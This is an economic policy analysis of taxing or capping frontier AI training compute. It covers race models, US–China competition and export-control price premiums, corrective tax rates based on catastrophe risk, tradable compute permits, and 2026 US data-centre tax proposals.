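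Gan's model assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever developers do, so it can't show what would happen if a tax also led them to buy fewer chips. It also leaves out revenue from customers in the meantime, which gives real developers a reason to do less research than they do in the model. Delay is valuable here only because safety knowledge keeps accumulating. If it didn't, delay would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer, so racing developers would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require it.

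### One developer or all of them?

A tax on only one developer affects that developer much more than a tax on all of them would, but it reduces total compute much less. In the $90 billion contest without fixed costs, a 100% tax on one of the three developers drives it out. The other two each raise their compute spending from $20 billion to $22.5 billion, so total compute falls by only 25%. If all three pay the same tax, total compute falls by half and none of them leaves. A country that taxes only its own developers puts them in the position of the single taxed developer.

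Gan gets a similar result for voluntary restraint. If one developer cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. A developer that cuts only to 10% achieves a similar share, 30%, of the reduction that would result if all three did so.

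The models give different results on whether rivals slow down when one developer does. In the simple contest, rivals speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to slow down if the first company's commitment is believable. In Gan's model, a small cut by one of three developers makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times as large as the business each company would keep without winning. In his main scenario the prize is exactly three times as large, so the others don't respond to a small cut. A government therefore could not count on one company's restraint, or on a tax that only one company pays, to slow the others.

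A uniform tax might also work by making restraint easier to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible whenever the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety. The companies race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, self-interest alone leads them to keep pace with safety. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

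Their model contains no development costs, so it cannot give a tax rate. It does show what a tax would need to change. Two companies that are level with each other, with safety just keeping up, earn more by pacing than by racing if:

effective hazard > (1 − speed of safety progress) × growth in profits from racing

The effective hazard is the constant risk of disaster that would make racing as costly as the actual risk does, and the speed of safety progress is measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Suppose racing would raise both companies' profits by 4% a month and safety advances at half their top speed. Pacing is then more profitable than racing if the effective hazard is above 2% a month. A charge that took half of the growth in profits would lower that threshold to 1%.

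In the middle range, such a charge might only have to be high enough to convince each company that the other will hold back. That rate could be much lower than the rate needed to outweigh the whole incentive to race. Secrecy makes this harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer companies can hide their best models before releasing them, the more they gain by breaking away, because a rival notices too late to respond. If the government published how much research compute each developer paid tax on, rivals would have earlier warning.

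## What if governments want the training to go ahead?

A uniform tax slows a race between companies because every company has to pay it. A government that wants a training run to go ahead can undo this by exempting the developer, handing the money back through a grant or contract, or carrying out the run itself.

A government that taxes its own project pays the tax to itself. Suppose a defence ministry has $10 billion to spend on training compute and a 100% tax doubles the price. The ministry can buy half as much compute, but the treasury collects the other $5 billion, and the legislature can return it. If the legislature would rather keep the money, it wants a smaller project, which it could have achieved by cutting the budget without a tax.

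### Grants and contracts that cancel the tax

A government can protect a private developer almost as easily. A matching grant pays a fixed share of whatever the developer spends on compute, including tax. It cancels the tax completely if that share is:

matching share = τ ÷ (1 + τ)

A government that wants the training to go ahead can cancel a tax of any rate with a grant, because the tax itself raises the money for the grant. In the illustrative run, which uses $1.2 billion of compute, a 100% tax raises the bill to $2.4 billion. A grant for half of that brings the developer's cost back to $1.2 billion, and the government pays out the same $1.2 billion it collects. The grant would have to cover one third of the bill under a 50% tax and three quarters under a 300% tax.

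A contract for a fixed sum cancels only part of the tax's effect. Suppose the government instead pays $1.2 billion for military use of the finished model, at no extra cost to the developer. The payment restores the profit the tax took away and, for the model worth $6 billion, raises the break-even rate from 333% to 433%. But each additional chip-hour still costs twice as much as it did before the tax, so the developer still has a reason to make the run smaller. To protect the full size of the run, the government would have to tie the payment to the model's performance or the compute used.

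An exemption for national-security work would be simpler than either but hard to limit to that work. A general-purpose model trained for the armed forces can also serve commercial customers, so every frontier developer would want a military contract to avoid the tax.

### What the American government wants

The Trump administration currently wants frontier training to go ahead. President Trump, whose administration calls AI "super intelligence" or "SI", told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that frontier American developers were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Trump also wants the most advanced forms of the technology to stay in American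 hands. A government with these views counts a delay to its own developers as a loss.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has also declared his opposition to anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. But Frudd quotes him as open to "reasonable" regulation, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A training tax near Anthropic's break-even rate would fail that test almost by definition, since it would use up all the future profits behind a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A 10% tax might pass, but it would delay training by only a few weeks.

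Some American politicians don't want the training to go ahead. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. Her party's view could matter more under a later government, but that government would still have to decide what to do about China.

### When only one country pays

The simple contest, in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute, also shows what happens if one country taxes training and its rival does not. If the prize is worth V, the first side pays p₁ for a unit of compute and the second pays p₂, then:

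first side's compute = V × p₂ ÷ (p₁ + p₂)²

first side's chance of winning = p₂ ÷ (p₁ + p₂)

The table uses an illustrative prize of $100 billion and values compute at its pre-tax price.

| Tax | First side's compute | Second side's compute | First side's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 billion | $25 billion | 50% |
| 100% on the first side | $11.1 billion | $22.2 billion | 33% |
| 100% on both | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion | 50% |

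When only the first side pays, its compute falls by 56% and its chance of winning drops from one half to one third. The untaxed rival cuts its compute by 11%, because it no longer needs as much to stay ahead. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, the taxed side reaches its planned size about six months late and the rival less than a month late.

The tax is a poor choice for a government that fears the rival more than the technology. It reduces the government's chance of winning by a third and delays the world's largest training run by less than a month. If the government cares only about who wins and when the frontier advances, the tax is worthwhile only if the government values a month of delay at least about a fifth as much as it values avoiding a rival's victory.

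A government that cares about catastrophe but not about who builds the technology would value the one-third fall in total compute if the danger grows with the number of large runs or if its own developers are the careless ones. If the danger comes from whichever run is largest, the government gains less than a month.

The result also depends on which side is ahead. Suppose compute costs the rival twice as much, so the first side has a two-in-three chance of winning. A 100% tax on the first side's compute makes the contest even. The first side cuts its compute by 44%, and the rival raises its own by 12.5% because it now has a better chance of winning. A leading country that taxes its developers could therefore encourage the country behind it to speed up.

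The tax is worse for the taxed country if both countries compete for a fixed supply of chips, because the pre-tax price falls until the rival buys whatever the taxed country gives up. In the equal contest, the taxed country's share of the chips falls from a half to a third, and the rival's compute rises by a third. The rival would then reach any given size about two months earlier than it would without the tax. An American training tax would therefore need strong export controls, or many of the chips it released could end up in China.

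### What export controls did to Chinese costs

Those controls are also the closest thing to a real test of more expensive compute. The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China since 2022, as Thubron recounts in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Smugglers buy the chips legally elsewhere and bring them into China, so the extra Chinese buyers pay works somewhat like a tax.

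The best-documented prices are for servers with eight Nvidia B300 chips. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard, covers prices up to April 2026. *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) gives the South China Morning Post's figures for November.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Premium |
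|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $0.59 million | $0.5 million | 18% |
| April 2026 | $1 million | $0.55 million | 82% |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | $0.4 to $0.55 million | 100% to 175% |
| November 2026 | $3 million | $0.55 to $1.2 million | 150% to 445% |

The ranges are wide because sources disagree about the American price. The November prices in China are uncertain too. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports offers of up to $3.4 million. However, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warns that many of the sellers could be middlemen or scammers.

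The first row may matter most for a tax. About three years after the controls began, Chinese buyers were paying only 18% extra for a banned server, because smuggling was cheap. The premium rose sharply after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 and smuggled servers became scarce. Cheap evasion would weaken a training tax in the same way. If a developer can avoid the tax by paying 18% more, a statutory rate of 300% raises its costs by no more than 18%.

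The later rows suggest that some buyers hardly respond to price. At American rental rates, $3 million would pay for about six years of continuous use of a B300 server, which is probably longer than the chips will be useful. But these may be the most desperate buyers, and many others have switched to alternatives. One reseller in Shenzhen said B300 servers had long been unavailable even to rent, which left older Nvidia chips as the best option. Those became more expensive too. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price by June.

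Other companies have turned to Chinese chips. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports a scramble for Huawei chips after a new model suggested they could perform very well. It also cites Nvidia's chief executive, who argues that China has enough green energy to make up for inefficient chips by using more of them. But Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and Trump puts the American lead at ten years.

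Neither man was measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones, and the lag in models could be much shorter than the lag in chips. The delay formula gives a rough estimate of the lag that the price premium alone would cause. If ε is 1, the 18% premium of late 2025 implies a lag of about five weeks, and the November premiums imply between seven months and just over a year. Most of the increase in the premium came too late to affect models released in 2026, so any longer lag that year had other causes, such as chips that developers could not get at any price.

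Higher costs have not kept Chinese developers out of the market. Morgan Stanley, cited by The Standard, found that their models' share of the world's token use reached 32% in March 2026, up from 5% a year earlier. That share reflects demand for cheap and popular models more than for the most capable ones, but it shows that developers can grow quickly while compute is expensive.

### Why controls are not a clean test of a tax

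A tax lets a developer buy as much compute as it is willing to pay for, while controls limit how much it can get. The price of a smuggled server shows what the last few buyers will pay, but not how much the average developer's costs have risen, because Chinese companies also use older chips and domestic ones, and until November 2026 they could freely rent the newest chips in other countries.

Prices also rose partly because Chinese companies wanted more compute, so the premiums, like American rents, give no direct estimate of ε.

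The controls also gave China a strong reason to make its own chips. Thubron notes that Beijing has pushed companies away from Nvidia and toward domestic suppliers. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, even though the United States allows their sale under licence. A training tax that covered all chips equally would not create this incentive, so the controls may understate how well a tax would work over several years. However, the American government could soon want to help its developers get around a tax, just as the Chinese government wants to help Chinese developers get around American policy.

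### Renting and building abroad

On 19 November 2026, the US made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. At 25% utilisation, 330 chips would need about 39 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, even if each were five times as fast as an H800.

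The rule had the opposite effects outside China. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule. Freedom Bunker reports that the American rental price fell 7% between October and late November, while rents in China rose by nearly 10% in the second half of November. The fixed-supply contest predicts this pattern, in which China pays more for chips and everyone else pays less.

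The rule shows that the American government is willing to regulate chips in other countries according to who uses them. A training tax could follow the same principle and cover American developers wherever they train.

Trump has threatened something close to this, although for the opposite purpose. On 20 November he said that American companies could build data centres in other countries, "but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump had not yet told his officials and gave no details. Fakti.bg's *Trump threatens ‘huge tax’ on data centers abroad* cites Axios's point that Congress imposes federal taxes, so it is unclear how he would impose one. He wants to keep construction at home and out of China's reach, and the same week the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for the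 power supplies that data centres need, according to AP.

Still, a tax on foreign data centres would solve one of the main problems with a domestic training tax, which is that developers can move. Suppose that training abroad costs a fraction m more than training at home. To remove the incentive to move, the foreign tax rate has to be at least:

(1 + τ) ÷ (1 + m) − 1

Suppose, again for illustration, that training abroad costs 20% more before tax. With a 100% domestic tax, the foreign tax would have to be 67% to make the costs equal. Without a foreign tax, a developer could train abroad for 40% less than at home.

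Many countries would welcome the move. Google plans to invest $15 billion in Finland, though Trump says he will not allow the project. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* mentions plans by Meta and Anthropic in Canada. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, says in Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* that his government still wants American data centres and that companies are safer if their infrastructure is not all in one country.

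A tax on building abroad would also leave gaps. It would not apply to foreign developers, and Trump did not say whether it would apply to data centres that American companies only lease. A company could avoid the tax by moving its headquarters as well as its chips, though the November rule makes this harder in some places. Chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exclusion for companies that have an American headquarters or parent, which a developer would lose if it left the United States.

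### Could the United States and China tax together?

If both countries charge the same tax rate, neither becomes less likely to win. Both spend less on chips, and each government keeps the tax it collects. The next table gives each country's expected share of the $100 billion prize minus the pre-tax cost of its compute. It leaves out any harm from the technology.

| Who charges a 100% tax | First country's gain | Second country's gain |
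|---|---|---|
| Neither | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Both | $37.5 billion | $37.5 billion |
| Only the first | $22.2 billion | $44.4 billion |

Both countries do better if both tax, but each can raise its gain from $37.5 billion to $44.4 billion by dropping out while the other keeps its tax. A joint tax can therefore last only if a country that breaks it loses at least $6.9 billion in some other way, such as through a penalty, a new race or a greater risk of catastrophe. A government that took the risk of catastrophe seriously might readily believe it would lose that much.

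One reason for optimism is that the U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to talk about such risks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. They then agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Frudd also quotes Trump as saying that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

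Sceptics say the talks have produced little. The two leaders agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The Taiwanese political scientist Kuo Yu-jen says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that China's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". China has also threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule, and Bessent says the agreement on military AI does not affect the race.

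The sceptics have the better case for now. Neither government has proposed a training tax even for its own developers, and a promise about military decisions is much easier to keep than one that slows a country's whole AI industry.

The two countries would also disagree about the form of the tax. Suppose American compute costs $1 a unit and Chinese compute costs $2, which gives the United States about a 67% chance of winning. An equal percentage tax preserves that lead, so China has little reason to like it. An equal charge of $1 a unit raises the prices to $2 and $3 and cuts the American chance to 60%. China might also ask for an end to export controls in return, which would reduce the American lead further.

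Matching grants would make a joint tax hard to verify. Either government could collect the full rate and quietly return the money through research grants, cheap electricity or defence contracts. An inspector who saw only tax receipts would think the country was complying. Each government would have to check how much compute the other side's developers used, and once both could do that, they could agree to limit compute directly.

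## What rate would the risk justify, and would a cap be surer?

Governments that can measure each other's compute still have to decide how much is too much. The tax rates discussed so far are those that would change developers' plans, but the danger may justify very different rates.

### The expected harm per dollar of compute

As a percentage of the price of compute, a corrective tax equal to the expected harm to others is:

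corrective rate = (added probability of catastrophe × cost to others) ÷ pre-tax cost of the taxed compute

Suppose, for illustration, that a run uses $1 billion of compute and a catastrophe would cost other people $100 trillion.

| Added probability | Expected harm | Corrective rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 million | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | 1,000% |
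| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | 10,000% |

No one can say with confidence which row describes a real run. There is no record of such catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so the probability has to come from judgement.

One way to estimate the risk from a single training run is to divide up an estimate for AI as a whole. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If that risk were spread evenly over $1 trillion of research compute, again an illustrative amount, a tax of 500% or 1,000% would match it. Jones's own baseline is a 1% risk, which would justify a tax of 100%.

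The cost of the catastrophe is nearly as uncertain. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, so $100 trillion corresponds to 10 million deaths. At that value, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would cost $3,400 trillion. Every rate in the table would then be 34 times higher, even without counting people abroad or future generations.

A corrective tax stops a run when the expected harm exceeds the developer's expected profit. The $6 billion model in the break-even example earns an expected profit of $4 billion, so the tax stops it if the run adds more than a 1 in 25,000 chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe. For the $20 billion model, the chance would have to exceed about 1 in 5,600. Below those probabilities, the justified rate is lower than the break-even rate, and by this reasoning the run should go ahead. Roughly the same comparison applies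 to a whole company. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offering price, so a corrective tax would take all of that value if the company's future research added a 1.5% chance of such a catastrophe.

All of these figures assume that the danger would not arise without the run. If a rival would train an equally capable model six months later, the run adds only the danger of having that model six months sooner, and the justified rate is much lower.

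### How much risk is worth taking?

People who agree about the probability can still disagree about whether to train. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that a society should accept in return for AI's benefits. In one of his models, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year and may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The largest acceptable risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

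| γ | Acceptable risk, faster growth only | Acceptable risk, faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming much richer. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of only about 7%. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because their value doesn't diminish in this way. A lower death rate, like a lower risk of extinction, improves people's chance of staying alive.

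*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is far stricter. Its baseline assumes that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, but allows a one-time extinction risk of only 0.28%. If the risk instead continued and rose with consumption, society should never develop the technology. A legislature would need some view on these thresholds, which are not themselves tax rates, to judge whether a deterrent tax was a loss or a gain.

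Jones's 2025 paper takes AI's development as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. It starts from a simple rule:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent. Jones considers 0.01 cautious. With a 1% risk and a life worth 180 times a year's consumption, the rule gives 1.8%, but his full model gives 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. The model's baseline assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.

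Because these inputs are guesses, Jones also runs 10 million simulations that draw the risk from a range of 0% to 2% and vary most of the other inputs. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it is zero, mostly because the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. When the risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP, and the best level is zero in only 13% of simulations. None of these results gives weight to future generations.

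Jones ends by asking, "Should we tax GPUs and use the revenue to fund safety research?" According to Stanford GSB (2026), he sees the race between developers as a prisoner's dilemma and still lists the tax among his ideas for easing it.

The tax could pay for a lot of safety research, though not the amounts in his model. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. Suppose frontier developers spend $100 billion a year on research compute and have an elasticity of one, so their total spending, including the tax, stays the same. A 100% tax would then raise $50 billion, and no rate could raise more than $100 billion. The corrective rate doesn't depend on how the government uses the money, but if the research lowered the risk, the rate should fall too.

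### Could the right tax be a subsidy?

Albrecht points out that under the corrective rule, if training benefits people who don't pay for it, the government should subtract those benefits from the harm. He suggests two such benefits. Chip makers learn to produce more cheaply as they produce more, and a general-purpose technology lets other industries invent things its makers didn't anticipate.

If each dollar of training compute brought $2 of such benefits, the corrective rate would fall by 200 percentage points. The 100% tax on a run that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe would become a 100% subsidy, but the tax on a run that adds a 1 in 1,000 chance would fall only from 10,000% to 9,800%.

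Albrecht makes this argument cautiously. He concedes that most of the learning may stay inside Nvidia, and he distrusts such arguments because anyone can assert that AI is wonderful or deadly. The two benefits he cites come from making and using chips in general, so a government could subsidise those activities while taxing frontier training.

AI's potential to extend lives is a stronger argument against the tax. If AI would lower the annual death rate by half a percentage point, each year of delay would lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.5% chance that everyone dies. The three to five months of delay that a 100% tax might eventually buy would therefore have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the total risk at 5% could easily believe the delay would do that, but someone who puts it at 0.1% could not.

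### Leaders and followers

The commenter who objected to Sammet and Wale's proposal argued that the first developer to reach a new size adds the most risk. That objection applies to any flat rate. Suppose ten developers each spend $1 billion on a run. The leader's run adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and each of the nine others adds 1 in 1,000,000. The correct rates are 1,000% for the leader and 10% for the followers. A flat tax that collected the same total would be 109%, which would charge the leader about a ninth of what it should pay and each follower about eleven times what it should pay.

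The moving threshold the commenter suggested might tax only models with at least, say, 30% of the leading model's parameters. If the threshold used compute instead, and frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year, a run as large as today's largest would become tax-free after about nine months. Developers would have a strong reason to let someone else go first, which would be useful as long as they all waited.

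The objection is right about flat rates but probably exaggerates the difference in risk between the leader's run and a follower's. A follower close behind gives the leader a reason to hurry, so the follower causes some of the danger in the leader's run. More developers with the same capability also means more chances for one of them to be careless. A graduated tax handles the problem with flat rates reasonably well if the legislature keeps updating its brackets, though a developer with better algorithms could still reach a dangerous capability first with a run small enough to be taxed at a low rate.

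### When developers don't believe in the danger

A corrective tax can also fail because developers and governments disagree about the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that can either release an algorithm to everyone at once or test it on a limited number of users first, then release it widely or withdraw it. The developer expects less harm than society does.

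They begin with a tax on harm after it happens, which works like full legal liability. This tax leads a developer to make exactly the right choices if the developer and society agree about the risk, but a developer that expects no harm will ignore it. An earlier version of the paper by Guerreiro and colleagues adds the problem of limited liability, since a company can't pay more than it owns. Anthropic's entire value at the offering price would cover only 1.5% of a $100 trillion catastrophe.

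A tax on training compute avoids both problems because the developer pays in advance, at a rate that reflects the government's estimate of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues find that even an advance tax needs two corrections, because an optimistic developer underestimates the harm it would suffer itself and expects so much from testing that it tests on too many people. Both corrections depend on the developer's private beliefs, so it could pretend to be pessimistic to lower its bill.

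Their formulas suggest that these corrections matter less for an irreversible catastrophe. The developer's own share of the harm is tiny compared with everyone else's. The correction for testing disappears if the developer can't reverse a release, because the test results then come too late to help. So their result is a strong argument against relying on liability but a weaker one against an advance tax. In their setting, a compute tax has a different fault: it charges the same for a carefully tested model as for an untested one.

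Guerreiro and colleagues would replace the tax with approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the algorithm or must test it, and then uses the test results to allow a wide release or order a withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, but it still needs its own estimate of the risk, which nobody has. Approval at release also comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use.

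### A price or a limit?

A government could avoid guessing how developers respond to a tax by capping the amount of compute they may use. It would then know how much compute they will use but not what the limit will cost, whereas a tax fixes the price and leaves the amount uncertain. The table shows both kinds of uncertainty. The last column gives the tax rate that would have had the same effect as the cap, which is also the price developers would pay for compute permits under the cap.

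| Price elasticity (ε) | Cut in compute from a 100% tax | Permit price if a cap halves compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 3,100% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 300% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 41% |

The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in 1974. His formula, which Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, sets out in lecture slides, can be written as:

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

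Here σ² measures the government's uncertainty about how much it costs developers to cut compute, c is how quickly the cost of a further cut rises as developers cut more, and b is how quickly the benefit of a further cut falls. The tax is better than the cap if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller.

Whether a tax or a cap on training compute is better depends partly on whether the danger rises smoothly with compute or jumps. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the danger jumps at 10²⁷. A government that expects an elasticity of one will set a 100% tax to halve the run. If the true elasticity is 0.5, the run will be 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, well past the threshold. If it is 2, the run will be half the size that would have been safe. A cap at 10²⁷ avoids both mistakes. If each additional operation adds about the same danger, missing the target matters less, and a tax lets a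 developer train more when the model is worth more.

A low elasticity makes c large, because developers that hardly respond to price must be giving up something valuable when they cut compute. The leading developers' elasticity is probably low, at least for the first year or two, so Weitzman's rule favours a tax for them unless the danger jumps sharply. A mistaken cap could therefore be very expensive, though this doesn't make a 100% tax effective.

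The formula doesn't include the government's uncertainty about the danger. A government that overestimates the danger will set a tax too high or a cap too low, and the average loss is the same either way, but only if the danger is unrelated to what the compute is worth to developers. Jones argues in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI is most likely to pose an existential risk if it is also capable enough to raise living standards enormously. If so, a tax lets developers train most when training is most dangerous, because a boom in expected profits would offset much of the tax. Under a cap, the same boom would only raise the price of permits.

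A constant tax delays developers only once, while a fixed cap becomes stricter every year as demand for compute grows. If developers would otherwise increase their compute fivefold each year, a cap that halves it now will cut it by 90% a year later. At an elasticity of one, the permit price will rise from 100% to 900% of the price of compute. A government that wants to slow growth without stopping it can raise the cap each year by less than developers would like, but it will also have to account for better algorithms.

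Some countries can use a tax while others use a cap. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that when harm crosses borders and each country's uncertainties are independent, each country does best by applying the original rule to its own costs and benefits.

### Tradable compute permits

A government that adopts a cap has to decide who may use the compute. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a system in which a regulator caps the total compute for high-stakes training runs and developers trade permits. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and one with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. If the permits for a run normally cost as much as the compute, a developer that needed half as many would pay 50% of the compute price for them, and one that needed twice as many would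 pay 200%. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

Christoph's model is the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first, and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. He acknowledges that compute, unlike emissions, is not itself harmful, and that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold.

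*AI Cap-and-Trade* also proposes permits, but to reduce waste and emissions and to help smaller companies compete. It describes two common ways to give permits away. Under grandfathering, each company receives permits for a fraction of the compute it used in the past. That would reward the developers that trained the most, and any warning would encourage them to train more before their use was measured. If a cap halved Anthropic's research compute from its recent pace of about $26 billion a year, and permits cost as much as the compute, free permits for the remainder would be a gift worth $13 billion a year. Under benchmarking, a company receives permits according to its output and a standard of efficiency. This discourages waste, but total compute can still grow with output, so it would not cap frontier training. An auction avoids these problems and, like a tax, raises money.

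Letting developers trade permits could itself be dangerous. In a carbon market it doesn't matter who emits a tonne of carbon dioxide, but one training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP may be much more dangerous than three runs of 10²⁷. If three developers each had permits for 10²⁷ FLOP, one could buy the others' permits and train the larger model without exceeding the cap. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. A limit on each run, which no developer could sell or save up, would address this danger better. With so few frontier developers, a permit market might also have only a handful of buyers, and a rich one could buy permits just to keep them from its rivals.

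### Why keep a tax?

A limit on the largest run gives developers no reason to economise below it. They could spend as much as they liked on experiments and improve their algorithms until a run within the limit produced a model as capable as the one the government meant to prevent. A tax on all research compute would slow that work. It would also pay for the evaluators and auditors that a limit needs. Faivre and Cen consider this funding one of the main reasons to tax AI.

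A tax also makes the cost of a mistake more predictable. If developers respond very little to price, halving their compute could push the permit price to thousands of percent of the price of compute, and the government would face strong pressure to issue more permits. It could relieve that pressure by selling extra permits at a fixed price, which would act as a ceiling and turn the cap into a tax once the permit price reached it. With a ceiling of 400% and an elasticity of one, the permits could not cut compute by more than 80%. The ceiling would also remove the cap's main advantage, because a developer willing to pay 400% could train a model of any size.

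It would probably be better to set a firm cap on the size of any single training run and tax the research compute below it. The cap should cover the runs a government most needs to prevent, because a tax authority can collect an underpayment the following year but cannot undo a training run.

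## How do the rates now proposed compare?

American lawmakers proposed several taxes on AI data centres in 2026, mostly to raise money or recover costs from the industry. None of the main proposals taxes training separately, and the highest rate anyone has suggested for data-centre receipts is 10%. Even if suppliers passed on the full tax, it would delay frontier training by only about three weeks.

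### What lawmakers have proposed

Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee in the next Congress, has the most detailed plan. The committee's Democratic staff describe it in *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) as a tax on data-centre operators' gross receipts at "a low single-digit rate". They say the plan "will not end data center development". According to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), Wyden's later draft bill still doesn't specify the rate, but would set a higher one for data centres that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) use. NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* presents Wyden's plan as an alternative to the moratorium that some progressive Democrats want.

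A company that runs its own models in its own data centre has no receipts to tax, so the staff would estimate minimum receipts from the data centre's costs plus a profit markup. This would apply, for example, to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and to data centres that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Anthropic spends several times that. The markup would have to be large to treat companies that make their own chips the same as those that buy them. The illustrative chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, so with a 50% markup, a company that makes its own would owe tax on $15,000, while one that buys it would owe tax on at least $40,000. The staff would also tax data centres in space that serve American customers, but they leave the question of how to treat foreign data centres for later.

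Senator Ruben Gallego proposes a 10% tax on data-centre revenue. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Moreno that would impose a 100% tax on the state and local incentives that large AI data centres receive. Because this tax applies only to the incentives, a data centre that turned them down would owe nothing.

Senator Mark Warner proposes to stop AI data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, unless the buildings meet a high environmental standard. Lautz and colleagues estimate that this would raise $29.9 billion between 2027 and 2036, or $18.2 billion after allowing for a slightly smaller economy. The first figure could be as low as $17.5 billion or as high as $46.6 billion, depending on how many data centres the proposal covered. Annual revenue would fall from $6.9 billion in 2027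 to minus $1.1 billion in 2036, as companies took the deductions they had postponed.

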